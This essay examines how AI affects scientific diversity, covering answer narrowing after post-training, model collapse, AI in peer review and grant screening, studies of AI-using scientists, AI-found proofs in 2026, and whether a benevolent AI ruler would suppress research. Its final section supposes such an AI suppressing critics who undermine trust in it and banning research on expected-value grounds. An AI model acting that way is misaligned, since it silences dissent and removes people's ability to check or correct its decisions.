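Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, tested 29 AI models with a question about public policy. They wrote 64 versions of a request for the best or most promising answer to climate change and gave each version to each model 50 times. They sorted the resulting 92,800 answers into 48 topics.

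The researchers used eight families of openly available models because these come in two versions. The base model has only learned to predict text. The second version has had further training, called post-training, to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Comparing the two shows what post-training changes.

Post-training made the answers less varied, and larger models gave less varied answers than small ones. Renewable energy gained most, with odds of appearing about 45 times as high in large post-trained models as in small base models. At that ratio, a topic in 10% of the small base models' answers would appear in about 83% of the large post-trained models' answers, or roughly eight times as often. Political and social change and alternative economic systems became rare. When Peter and colleagues asked about poverty and homelessness instead, post-training made universal basic income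 and retraining for workers more common in the answers, and reforms affecting landlords less common.

Post-training made the open models mention nuclear power less often, but four newer commercial models mentioned it much more often. Topics can apparently fall out of favour and return as developers change their methods, whether or not the evidence has changed. Such shifts would partly cancel out among many human advisers, but they would affect everyone at once if everyone relied on the same generation of models.

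Some of the narrowing comes from the prompt, which called for the best solution, often in one sentence. A model that always chose renewable energy would be following that instruction, and a panel of engineers might give much the same answer. The study is better evidence of the direction of the change, from political answers towards technical ones, than of how much variety a careful user would lose. A well-meaning developer could cause such a shift by accident, since post-training is meant to make answers safer and more useful.

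### Newer models and different prompts

The sameness persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 of them, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, by asking for metaphors on 12 topics. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, about what Jiang and colleagues had found with older models. In the climate study, the four commercial models gave more varied answers than the large open models but no more varied than the small ones. The commercial models were cheap, fast versions, such as GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku, so stronger models might do better.

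Changing the prompt has more effect, at least on the wording. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different. The poet prompt nearly tripled one measure of the spread of answers across all 15 models. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea also fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that an AI labeller could classify.

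But the number of ideas barely changed. Schaeffer and colleagues' count, which gives little weight to rare ideas, rose from 3.3 to 4.0 under the poet prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. The labeller also failed to classify about twice as many answers as before, so the count may have missed some new ideas. For now, there is good evidence that a research council could get more varied prose by changing its prompts, but only weak evidence that it could get more hypotheses.

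Peter and colleagues got similar results when they asked the commercial models to brainstorm before answering. Renewable energy became a little less dominant, but alternative economic systems stayed rare and clean transport became rarer. A specialised model, ClimateGPT, covered a range of topics closer to that of the base models. Peter and colleagues take this as support for using many specialised systems instead of a few general ones. The support is slim, because they tested only one specialised model, and it may have differed from the others for reasons unrelated to its speciality.

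### Models that learn from one another

Today's models learned mostly from human writing. Later models will learn increasingly from text that earlier models wrote, so an idea that one generation drops may be missing from the next generation's training data. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether having several models slows this loss.

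Hodel and West started with identical copies of a small language model and a fixed amount of Wikipedia text. In one version, a single model trained on all the text. In others, they divided the same text at random among 2, 4 or 16 models. Each model then wrote continuations of the passages in its share. Hodel and West pooled these continuations, shuffled them, dealt them out equally and trained the models on them. They repeated this for ten rounds, measuring after each round how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text not used in training.

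The single model did best at first because it had all the text to learn from, but it then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly because each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved over the rounds. Four models had the best average over all ten rounds, and a single model was best only if the experiment stopped after two or three. When Hodel and West used a model nearly three times as large, the single model deteriorated faster, and 16 models did best over the ten rounds.

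Dividing a fixed amount of text among more models leaves each with less to learn from, so it is worthwhile only if the models keep learning from each other's output for long enough.

Hodel and West's explanation is that a model gains little from training on its own output, which contains only what it has already learned, including its mistakes. Another model's output, they say, may contain something it has lost. Dividing the text also helps because each model in a large group trains on less of the poor text of later rounds, but further tests suggested that this could not account for the whole difference.

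The setting is far from a real society. The models had between 124 million and 355 million parameters, while leading systems probably have trillions. They differed only in which random slice of one encyclopedia they were given, whereas rival companies or countries might build systems that differ much more. Predicting the next words of an article is also a poor stand-in for discovering something new.

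Most importantly, the main experiment never gave the models new information about the world. Hodel and West also tried a version in which a tenth of the text in every round was real Wikipedia text. All the groups did better, the single model gained the most, and the gaps between the groups shrank, although the best number of models stayed about the same. Fresh evidence and a variety of models therefore seem to be partial substitutes. Relying on one system would be less risky than the main experiment suggests if an AI-run order kept running experiments and training its systems on the results, but riskier if it let AI write most of what AI later read.

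### AI in peer review

An AI system that suggests dull ideas might still recognise good ones. The largest trials of AI as a judge have been at computer science conferences, which review full papers much as journals do and now receive tens of thousands of submissions. So far, the organisers have mostly left the decisions to people.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in which an AI system assessed human reviews rather than papers. It told reviewers where they had been vague, rude or mistaken, and they were free to ignore its comments. The system commented on nearly 19,000 randomly chosen reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least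 one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Thakkar and colleagues did not sort the papers by how unconventional they were. Their system might have helped unusual work, because it prompted reviewers to justify vague complaints, and the team cites "not novel" as a typical one. The system was not meant to add its own criticisms. Using AI this way keeps the same number of human judges and makes each of them explain more.

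AAAI went further for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system wrote a full review of each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper. The system gave no scores or recommendations. Every paper still had at least two human reviews, and senior committee members, who could see all the reviews, made the decisions.

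Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones for finding technical errors and raising points they had not considered. Their most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. The respondents were volunteers who knew which reviews came from the AI, so their answers may partly reflect their existing views of AI. But a separate test had a similar result. Biswas and colleagues inserted faults into published papers, and the system caught 76% of the faults in correctness and 45% of those in significance.

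This combination could hurt unconventional work if the AI made the decisions. Early papers on a new approach often have technical gaps and are interesting mainly for what they might lead to. A judge that is better at seeing gaps than promise would tend to mark them down. In the pilot, human judges could correct for this, and only 14% of the reviewers and committee members surveyed said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

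*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organisers randomly assigned some papers and human reviewers to either a ban on AI or a policy that allowed limited help. Under the second policy, reviewers could use AI to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the work. The acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%.

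Equal acceptance rates do not show that the conference accepted the same kinds of papers, because the rate would be unchanged even if AI help had moved a hundred places from unusual papers to ordinary ones. Some reviewers also broke the rules, which made the two policies harder to compare. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used AI anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. Heavy workloads were a common reason.

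Kim and colleagues' finding matters for an AI-run order even though their trial gave AI no authority, because overworked people may hand their judgement to AI without any decision by the institution. A conference's organisers could believe they had 17,000 independent reviewers while a large share of them consulted the same two or three models.

### AI in grant decisions

A researcher can usually send a rejected paper to another conference with the work already done, but if a grant proposal is rejected, the work may never be done. Then nobody finds out whether the rejection was a mistake.

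Funders have used AI mostly to remove weak proposals early, as the "la Caixa" Foundation did with a human check and CRANE did at first without one. Neither case has yet shown how such tools treat unconventional ideas. CRANE could provide some evidence by publishing the human scores of the proposals its tool rejected and describing how unusual each one was.

Thelwall, Yusuf and colleagues, who ran the test on British grant applications, consider early screening one of the more promising uses, although their best model still agreed only weakly with human judges. Its agreement with individual panel members was 0.14, against 0.38 between the panel members themselves. That gap is partly misleading, because panel members saw the first reviewers' scores before giving their own, while the model saw only two sections of each application. Human judges can share errors too, and showing them each other's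 scores can easily lead them to do so.

The best-known case of AI being used to cancel grants is from the United States. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, described using ChatGPT and keywords related to diversity, equity and inclusion to make cuts. The cuts included humanities grants. In March 2026, the American Historical Association and other plaintiffs asked a court to rule in their favour, citing sworn testimony about the role of DOGE staff, according to the association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026). In May, a judge found the cancellations unlawful.

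Here people chose the target and used AI to help find it, so the case is weak evidence of what an AI would choose to cut. It does suggest that AI makes suppression easier. The Catholic Church needed educated readers to find forbidden ideas in books, while an official with a chatbot can search thousands of project descriptions in an afternoon and may condemn a project for its topic, whatever its quality. The researchers got a ruling in their favour because the court did not answer to the people who had cancelled the grants.

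### Do AI judges penalise unusual work?

There is little evidence on whether AI judges treat unorthodox proposals more harshly than human reviewers do. Several related studies compare AI and human judgements of ordinary papers instead.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared human ratings of 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026 with ratings from three AI models. The conference presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few for talks. Human reviewers had rated the papers chosen for talks above the posters, but none of the models reproduced this difference. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic rated the papers chosen for talks lower than people did, and all three models used a narrower part of the scale than people did. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) examined papers from earlier conferences and found that AI ratings were usually higher than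 human ones, but less so for the papers that people liked best.

If this pattern is general, AI judges are worse than people at telling excellent work from adequate work. That would matter to a funder that can afford only one proposal in ten. But it is not evidence that AI judges are biased against unorthodox ideas, because human experts had already favored the papers chosen for talks. Those experts might have rejected a paper that challenged their beliefs, and an AI might have rated it higher than they did.

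AI systems also disagree about what is new. *PRISM* (2026) examined reviewers' statements about the novelty of papers. Human reviewers called the work novel in 62% of these statements, an AI reviewer called SEA in 83%, and another, DeepReview, in 41%. AI judges therefore have no common bias for or against novelty, and a society that used only one of them would get a lenient or a severe judge depending on which it chose. A reviewer can also call a paper novel without recommending it, since an idea can be both new and wrong.

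Some evidence suggests that AI judges favour work that resembles their own. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by AI than to human papers on matching topics. The researchers then asked two people to judge each of the 15 pairs where the AI paper had the largest lead. Of the 30 verdicts, 17 favoured the human paper, 10 favoured the AI paper and 3 were ties. These were the most extreme pairs, so the typical disagreement is presumably smaller. But even a mild preference could narrow research over time, because applicants would learn what succeeds. Some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that authors would start writing to suit the AI.

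Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 chatbot answers and compared the ratings with scores from AI judges. The AI scores followed the average human score less closely for answers that people disagreed about. Heterodox proposals divide experts almost by definition, so AI might be least reliable at judging them. But part of the effect may be statistical, because when people are split, the average tends to fall near the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation for any judge to predict. The answers also came from everyday requests, not from research.

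A direct test would give human and AI reviewers pairs of proposals matched on methods, cost and writing quality, with one proposal accepting the field's main theory and the other rejecting it. Researchers could then measure how many points each kind of reviewer takes off for disagreeing with the theory. They would also need to know which of the rejected theories were true, because reviewers should take points off for ideas that are probably false. Researchers could use old controversies that have since been settled, but the training data of today's models includes the outcomes. If an AI approved Wegener's proposal to study moving continents, its approval would not show that it could judge an unproven idea. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to train a model solely on texts from before the dispute was settled, or collect AI verdicts on current disputes and wait for the results.

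## What has happened to science since researchers adopted AI

Natural scientists have used some form of AI for decades, so their papers can show how thousands of researchers, each with a career to build, change what they study once AI is available. Most tests of AI judges can't show this because they examine one decision at a time.

### Who gains from using AI

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. Twelve experts then labelled a sample of 1,320 papers without seeing the model's classifications. The model scored 0.875 against their labels, where 1 would mean it missed no AI papers and flagged no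 others. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, 0.75% of the total.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Junior scientists who used AI took 7.33 years on average to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for the rest. People who take up new tools may be more ambitious or better funded to begin with. The researchers still found an advantage when they compared scientists in similar early-career positions, but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause.

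Teams that used AI were also smaller, mainly because they had fewer beginners. They averaged 1.99 scientists who had never led a project, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The number of established scientists differed much less, averaging 3.58 in teams that used AI and 4.01 in the others. Scientists may just be spread across more teams. But if AI now does the work that beginners used to learn from, a field could later run short of people who can check its results.

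### How much ground the papers cover

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a measure they call knowledge extent. Software gives each paper a position in a space of 768 dimensions, based on its title and abstract, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of papers at positions p₁ to pₙ, the centre c is the average position. The knowledge extent is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

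KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖.

Suppose five papers lay along a single line at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Their centre would be 4 and their knowledge extent 6. If the last paper were at 9 instead, the centre would be 3.8 and the extent 5.2, so one unusual paper can change the result a good deal. To reduce this effect, Hao and colleagues sampled 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that did not from each discipline, and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept the samples equal in size because a larger sample is more likely to contain an unusual paper.

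The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. AI papers were also less evenly spread across topics, so the finding doesn't depend only on the few most distant papers.

The 4.63% figure describes a distance, so it does not mean that that share of topics has disappeared. It also compares AI papers with other papers, not science today with science before AI. Adding 300,000 AI papers to 41 million others cannot remove a topic from the literature. Science as a whole narrows only if people who take up AI abandon other topics and nobody replaces them. Papers that share any method probably resemble each other more than papers picked at random. It would help to know whether papers that rely on another method, such as electron microscopy, also cover less ground.

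Hao and colleagues examined why AI papers cluster in certain topics. A topic's popularity, its earlier impact and its priority for funders were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used. The amount of available data mattered much more. AI is most useful where plenty of data already exists, so scientists who want to use it choose those topics. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, which often have little data, get less attention.

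Thousands of scientists with many different patrons moved toward the same kind of work because each of them benefited. No censor or central funder had to direct them. Rival centres are evidently not enough to prevent narrowing when they all reward the same kind of work. A single benevolent authority might do better if it paid people to collect data on neglected questions, but worse if it ranked proposals by their chance of a quick result, because projects with plenty of data would usually win.

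### Crowds that don't talk

Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same work cite each other. Five papers that cite an original paper form ten pairs, so there can be at most ten citations among them. If there are four, their follow-on engagement is 40%. For n papers with k citations among them, it is 2k/(n(n − 1)). Engagement was 22% lower among papers that cited AI research than among papers that cited other research.

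An AI paper and its citing papers together covered 3.46% more ground than a comparable group without AI, so AI papers don't lead only to narrow work. The trouble seems to be that later papers all cite one famous paper but not each other. Among papers that cited the same work, the closest pairs that did not cite each other were 76.51% closer together than the closest pairs that did. Some researchers had probably done nearly the same work without knowing it.

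In Zollman's simulations, scientists who communicated less were more likely to keep a neglected method in use. The scientists in Hao and colleagues' study also communicate less, but they don't seem to get that benefit because they work on a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues note, however, that some overlap can help scientists replicate and extend each other's results.

Most of the AI in the study is old, and the most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks that recognise images. The data end in early 2025, little more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Results for those years agree with the earlier ones but are preliminary. A chemist who asked a chatbot for a hypothesis and never mentioned it would also be counted as not having used AI. Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and computer science because researchers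 in those fields develop AI methods themselves.

### More papers, and harder to sort

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied newer tools in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*. They searched 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, for statistical signs of AI-written text. They treated an author's first manuscript with such signs as the point when that author adopted AI, then compared the author's output before and after with the output of similar authors who had not adopted it. After adoption, output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background.

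Comparing authors with their own past removes many, but not all, of the differences between people who like new tools and people who don't. For example, someone who turned to AI because she had three projects ready to write up would have published more that year anyway.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that before language models, papers with more complex prose tended to be better, but among papers written with AI help, the relationship reversed. Busy reviewers can no longer use careful writing as a rough guide to careful thinking, just as the number of papers they have to judge is rising. More output can then slow discovery if good papers become harder to find.

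Their evidence on narrowing is more encouraging. People who adopted AI read and cited a wider range of earlier work, including books and newer, less-cited papers. This is compatible with what Hao and colleagues found, because adopters may still have written about fewer topics. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the team counted only references they could confirm were real and began a separate project on references that AI had invented.

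### What AI proved in 2026

Both studies ended before AI began solving famous problems in mathematics and computer science. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Seven weeks later, two proofs appeared of VP ≠ VNP, a statement that computer scientists had tried to prove since the late 1970s.

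The statement is about a sum called the permanent. To compute it for a square table of numbers, you choose one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the chosen numbers together, and add up the products from every possible choice. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, which has six products. Three of them (45, 84 and 96) add up to 225, and so do the other three (48, 72 and 105), so the permanent is 450. The determinant, which is more familiar, subtracts the second three products from the first three, which gives 0.

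A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion products, but a shortcut lets a computer find its determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, at least for methods built from addition and multiplication. The new theorem proves his conjecture by showing that, as the table grows, the number of steps these methods need to compute the permanent eventually exceeds any fixed power of the number of rows.

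An internal Claude model at Anthropic found one of the proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026). OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, 23 November. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The better-known question of P versus NP remains open. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that ordinary computers can manipulate numbers in ways the theorem does not cover.

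Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the true count can be from that estimate. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

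### Proofs that surprised the experts

Laboratory tests had found that AI models tend to give conventional answers to open questions, but the mathematical results fit that finding less well. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the minimum number of steps needed to multiply two tables of numbers grows roughly as the square of the number of rows. OpenAI's models proved that the right power is 9/4, as Aaronson's post of 25 November 2026 describes. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve.

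The route to VP ≠ VNP was also unexpected. Both proofs relied partly on diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the subject. Neither used the advanced geometry that a long-running research programme had applied to the problem.

An AI that learned from experts' writing can therefore contradict the experts, at least where a proof can settle the matter. This doesn't show that it would have funded a person who wanted to contradict them, because a proposal has no proof to check yet and the judge has to go by what seems likely. Claims in biology are also harder to settle, because an experiment may take years and still leave room for argument.

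The two companies' models may also approach problems in similar ways. Aaronson's first impression was that they had proved VP ≠ VNP by similar methods, though there may be only one practical way to prove it. If those methods had failed, trying a second model might have helped less than one would expect from a model with a different owner.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs within a day. On 21 November, Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to turn the proof into ordinary mathematical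 prose had passed 250,000 pages, and that he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alpöge understood the strategy he had followed, but at that point mathematicians had no proof that anyone could read from start to finish.

People can rely on a computer-checked theorem without trusting the AI that proved it, because the checking programs are much simpler than the AI and outsiders can run them. People still have to understand the theorem well enough to confirm that the code states it correctly. This protects against a mistaken authority, but only for knowledge that can take the form of a proof.

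Human understanding caught up much better with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about random data by reading exponentially less of the data than an ordinary computer would need. Physical Superintelligence, a startup, ran its research system on an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day, according to its paper *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026).

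The company shared the proof with four researchers at MIT and Stanford, who had proved a special case in August. They worked through it and published an explanation. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises the argument into four main steps and connects each to earlier human work. It proves a numerically weaker version of the theorem to make the main ideas clearer. Anthropic's public models helped the researchers, so AI contributed to understanding the proof as well as discovering it.

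When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof of the conjecture, which he had posed with Andris Ambainis. He says he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He thinks people would very probably have proved it with some more years. He was also tired, and wondered when, if ever, researchers would have time to digest so many results.

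A shortage of specialists may become the main limit on understanding. The four researchers already knew the subject well, and very few people do. AI can now produce proofs much faster than specialists can study them, and students who expect AI to solve the next problem first have less reason to become specialists. The model in which good advice lowers effort predicts that they will put in less effort. But good explanations also make learning easier, and a short proof by AI may teach more than no proof.

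### Testing whether authors understand their papers

Computer scientists have begun to treat understanding as something to check separately. The programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, explained its rules for 2027 by writing that AI now makes it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee worried that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own talks.

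STOC requires each submission to include a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. The presenter must be a person, and a reviewer may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors may use AI in the research itself but must disclose any substantial use. Each author may be listed on at most five papers. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665.

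The rule gives authors a reason to study what their AI has found. It could also delay good results if a conference rejects a correct and important theorem because nobody could present it well. That harm is small as long as authors can still post their papers online, which STOC requires them to do before they submit. The conference can use the videos to check whether authors understand their results, but other researchers can't learn from them because they will remain private.

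Employers face a similar problem. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts writes that junior researchers don't know how a hiring committee will value a proof they did not devise. She recommends a practice common in Europe, where committees read three papers each applicant selects and do not count the rest. This removes the reward for producing papers in bulk, but applicants could still submit three papers they don't understand. According to Fortnow's November 2026 post *How Will We Judge?*, a group of American theorists went further, urging committees to consider at most three recent works and to test how well candidates understand them.

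Sometimes researchers contribute a lot to a proof they did not find. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They wrote that an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the result, simplified it and made it clearer. Other people can now learn the method because of their work, but an employer who asked only who had the idea would give them no credit.

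### What became of the three kinds of discovery

| Case | Discoveries made by humans | Discoveries available to humans | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists using AI, 1980–2025 | More papers each, on a narrower range of topics | Probably more where data are plentiful | At risk if fewer beginners train |
| Authors using language models | More papers, of less certain quality | More, but harder to find | Wider reading, but no direct measure |
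| VP ≠ VNP | AI found the proofs | One more theorem | Experts could outline a proof the next day |
| Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician and AI shared the work | One more theorem | No readable full proof on 21 November |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | AI found the proof, building on human work | One more theorem | Four specialists understood it and explained it |

In mathematics, the number of discoveries available to people rose very quickly in 2026, but the number that people made without AI probably did not. In some areas that number may already have fallen, as AI solved problems that people had spent years on. People's understanding of mathematics also grew, but more slowly than the number of theorems. So the share of mathematics that anyone understands may be shrinking, even though the total amount understood is growing.

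None of this is direct evidence about a single AI authority, because competing companies produced these results and none of their systems decided what research people were allowed to do. The competition appears to have helped. OpenAI's October release did not include the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which surprised Aaronson, but a startup using another company's model proved it. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Two months later, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a stronger one.

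The proof of VP ≠ VNP suggests the opposite. If either company had not existed, the world would still have had a proof on the same day, and a planner could have used the second company's computers for something else. Rivalry also encouraged secrecy. Aaronson knew about the proof of his conjecture for several weeks before he was free to mention it. But we don't know whether either company would have spent so much on mathematics without the other to beat.

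## Would a benevolent AI avoid the failures of earlier patrons?

The patrons who did the most harm to science were usually frightened, ignorant or both. Ming emperors feared the omens a rebel might find in the sky, and Stalin could not tell a good biologist from a bad one. A benevolent AI would not be frightened or ignorant in these ways, so its supporters can reasonably ask why it would repeat those mistakes.

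### A ruler with nothing to fear

Much of the suppression in history protected somebody's position. In 2026, some defenders of concentrated power argued that a ruler who commanded an obedient and extremely capable AI would be truly secure, and would therefore behave much better. No past ruler was secure in this way. A monarch could expect to die if he was deposed, perhaps with his family, so he had reason to treat critics as enemies.

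Past rulers also relied on subordinates who gained by deceiving them. In 1959, the party chief of the Ryazan region promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. He had so many animals slaughtered to reach the target that production collapsed afterwards. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from criticism and, with an adviser that never lied, would seldom act on false reports.

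An AI that was benevolent from the start would not need improving. It could let a physicist publish a result that embarrassed the government, because embarrassment would not threaten anything it cared about. But it might still decide that people were better off trusting it, and that a critic who weakened this trust was doing harm. Its concern for others could then give it some of the same motives as a ruler protecting himself.

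Even if its own position were secure, a benevolent ruler would have a reason to restrict research, because some knowledge could kill people. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

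Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require global cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

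Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. To keep the secret, a government would have had to close every university physics department, and it could not have explained why without giving the secret away. He expects this would have failed anyway, because some of the excluded physicists would have guessed the reason and scientists in other countries would have made the same discovery.

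A worldwide AI government might make such a ban work, since no scientist would be beyond its reach. This would save civilisation if the danger was real. But if the AI was mistaken, the ban could last much longer than one enforced by a single country, and the secrecy would stop outsiders from checking the decision.

Even a small risk could justify blocking research. Suppose an AI that simply counts lives is considering medical research that would save 100,000 people but has one chance in 10,000 of leading to a devastating weapon. If the weapon killed 15% of the roughly 8 billion people alive, 1.2 billion would die. The expected loss would be 120,000 lives, more than the research would save, so the AI would refuse. But if the true chance was one in a million, the expected loss would be only 1,200 lives, and refusing would be a serious mistake. Nobody can measure probabilities this small with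 any confidence, and banning the research removes one way of learning more about them.

Bostrom would rather slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones than restrict research in general. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers and support better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He thinks stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation, and he calls censorship a stopgap at best.

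Bostrom's argument can even favour freer research under an AI-run order. His more general remedies are extremely effective policing and global governance, and an order that had both could let people learn how a weapon works because it could stop them from building one. But policing does not help when the experiment itself is dangerous. It could also be very intrusive. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Scientists who knew a machine was always monitoring them might keep their stranger ideas to themselves.

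People disagree about how far he endorses such measures. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises his plan as a supposed cure-all. A reader's comment on the essay replies that he also discusses the dangers of surveillance and thinks the case for it is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

A benevolent AI would probably suppress different subjects than past rulers did. Historians and cosmologists would have less to fear than they did under emperors and popes. Biologists, chemists and AI researchers might have more to fear, because their discoveries are easier to turn into weapons.

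### A patron that understands the science

An AI patron that had read the whole literature on plant breeding would have asked Lysenko for his germination figures. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that AI might improve decisions outside the laboratory as well. He thinks any advanced civilisation will know the germ theory of disease and quantum mechanics. He expects that AI can also make progress on questions that people now treat as matters of opinion, such as what a new law will do or what a foreign leader intends. Some people already forecast such things better than others, which suggests there is something to learn.

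His main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he estimates did more than $10 trillion of damage. He thinks it would have been worth spending $100 billion in one year to prevent a pandemic in the next. Trusted AI advisers could have made that clear beforehand, and could have told local officials in Wuhan to report the first cases instead of playing them down. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held up other laboratories' tests while its own faulty test was delayed. Advisers could have shown the country's leaders how much the delay in testing would harm them.

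The vaccines are the part of Shulman's example closest to heterodoxy. He says that people who understood the subject deeply were more likely to think vaccines could arrive faster than ever before, while many others relied too heavily on how slow past trials had been. A competent adviser would have sided with the first group, which turned out to be right.

Shulman's AI advisers could sway politicians without the power to give orders. If everyone knew what the most reliable AI recommended, a politician who ignored it would look much worse when things went wrong, while one who followed it could deflect the blame.

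The same pressure could discourage a funder from backing unusual research. Suppose an AI correctly gives a project a 5% chance of success. A funder who backs such projects will look foolish 19 times out of 20, even if one success would cover the cost of all twenty. The AI could protect the funder from blame by recommending the gamble. But if it wrongly put the chance at one in a thousand and advised against the project, fear of blame could deter funders, the only people in a position to prove it wrong.

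People would also need a way to know when to trust the AI. Shulman's example is someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate the company that made it. People could test the AI, but most tests use questions whose answers experts think they already know. Suppose experts are right about 98 questions out of 100. An AI that repeats their opinions also gets 98 right. Another AI, which reasons more independently, gets 95 right, including one of the two that the experts get wrong. The first AI scores higher, but only the second could correct an expert. If the experts write the answer key, they will mark that correction as a mistake.

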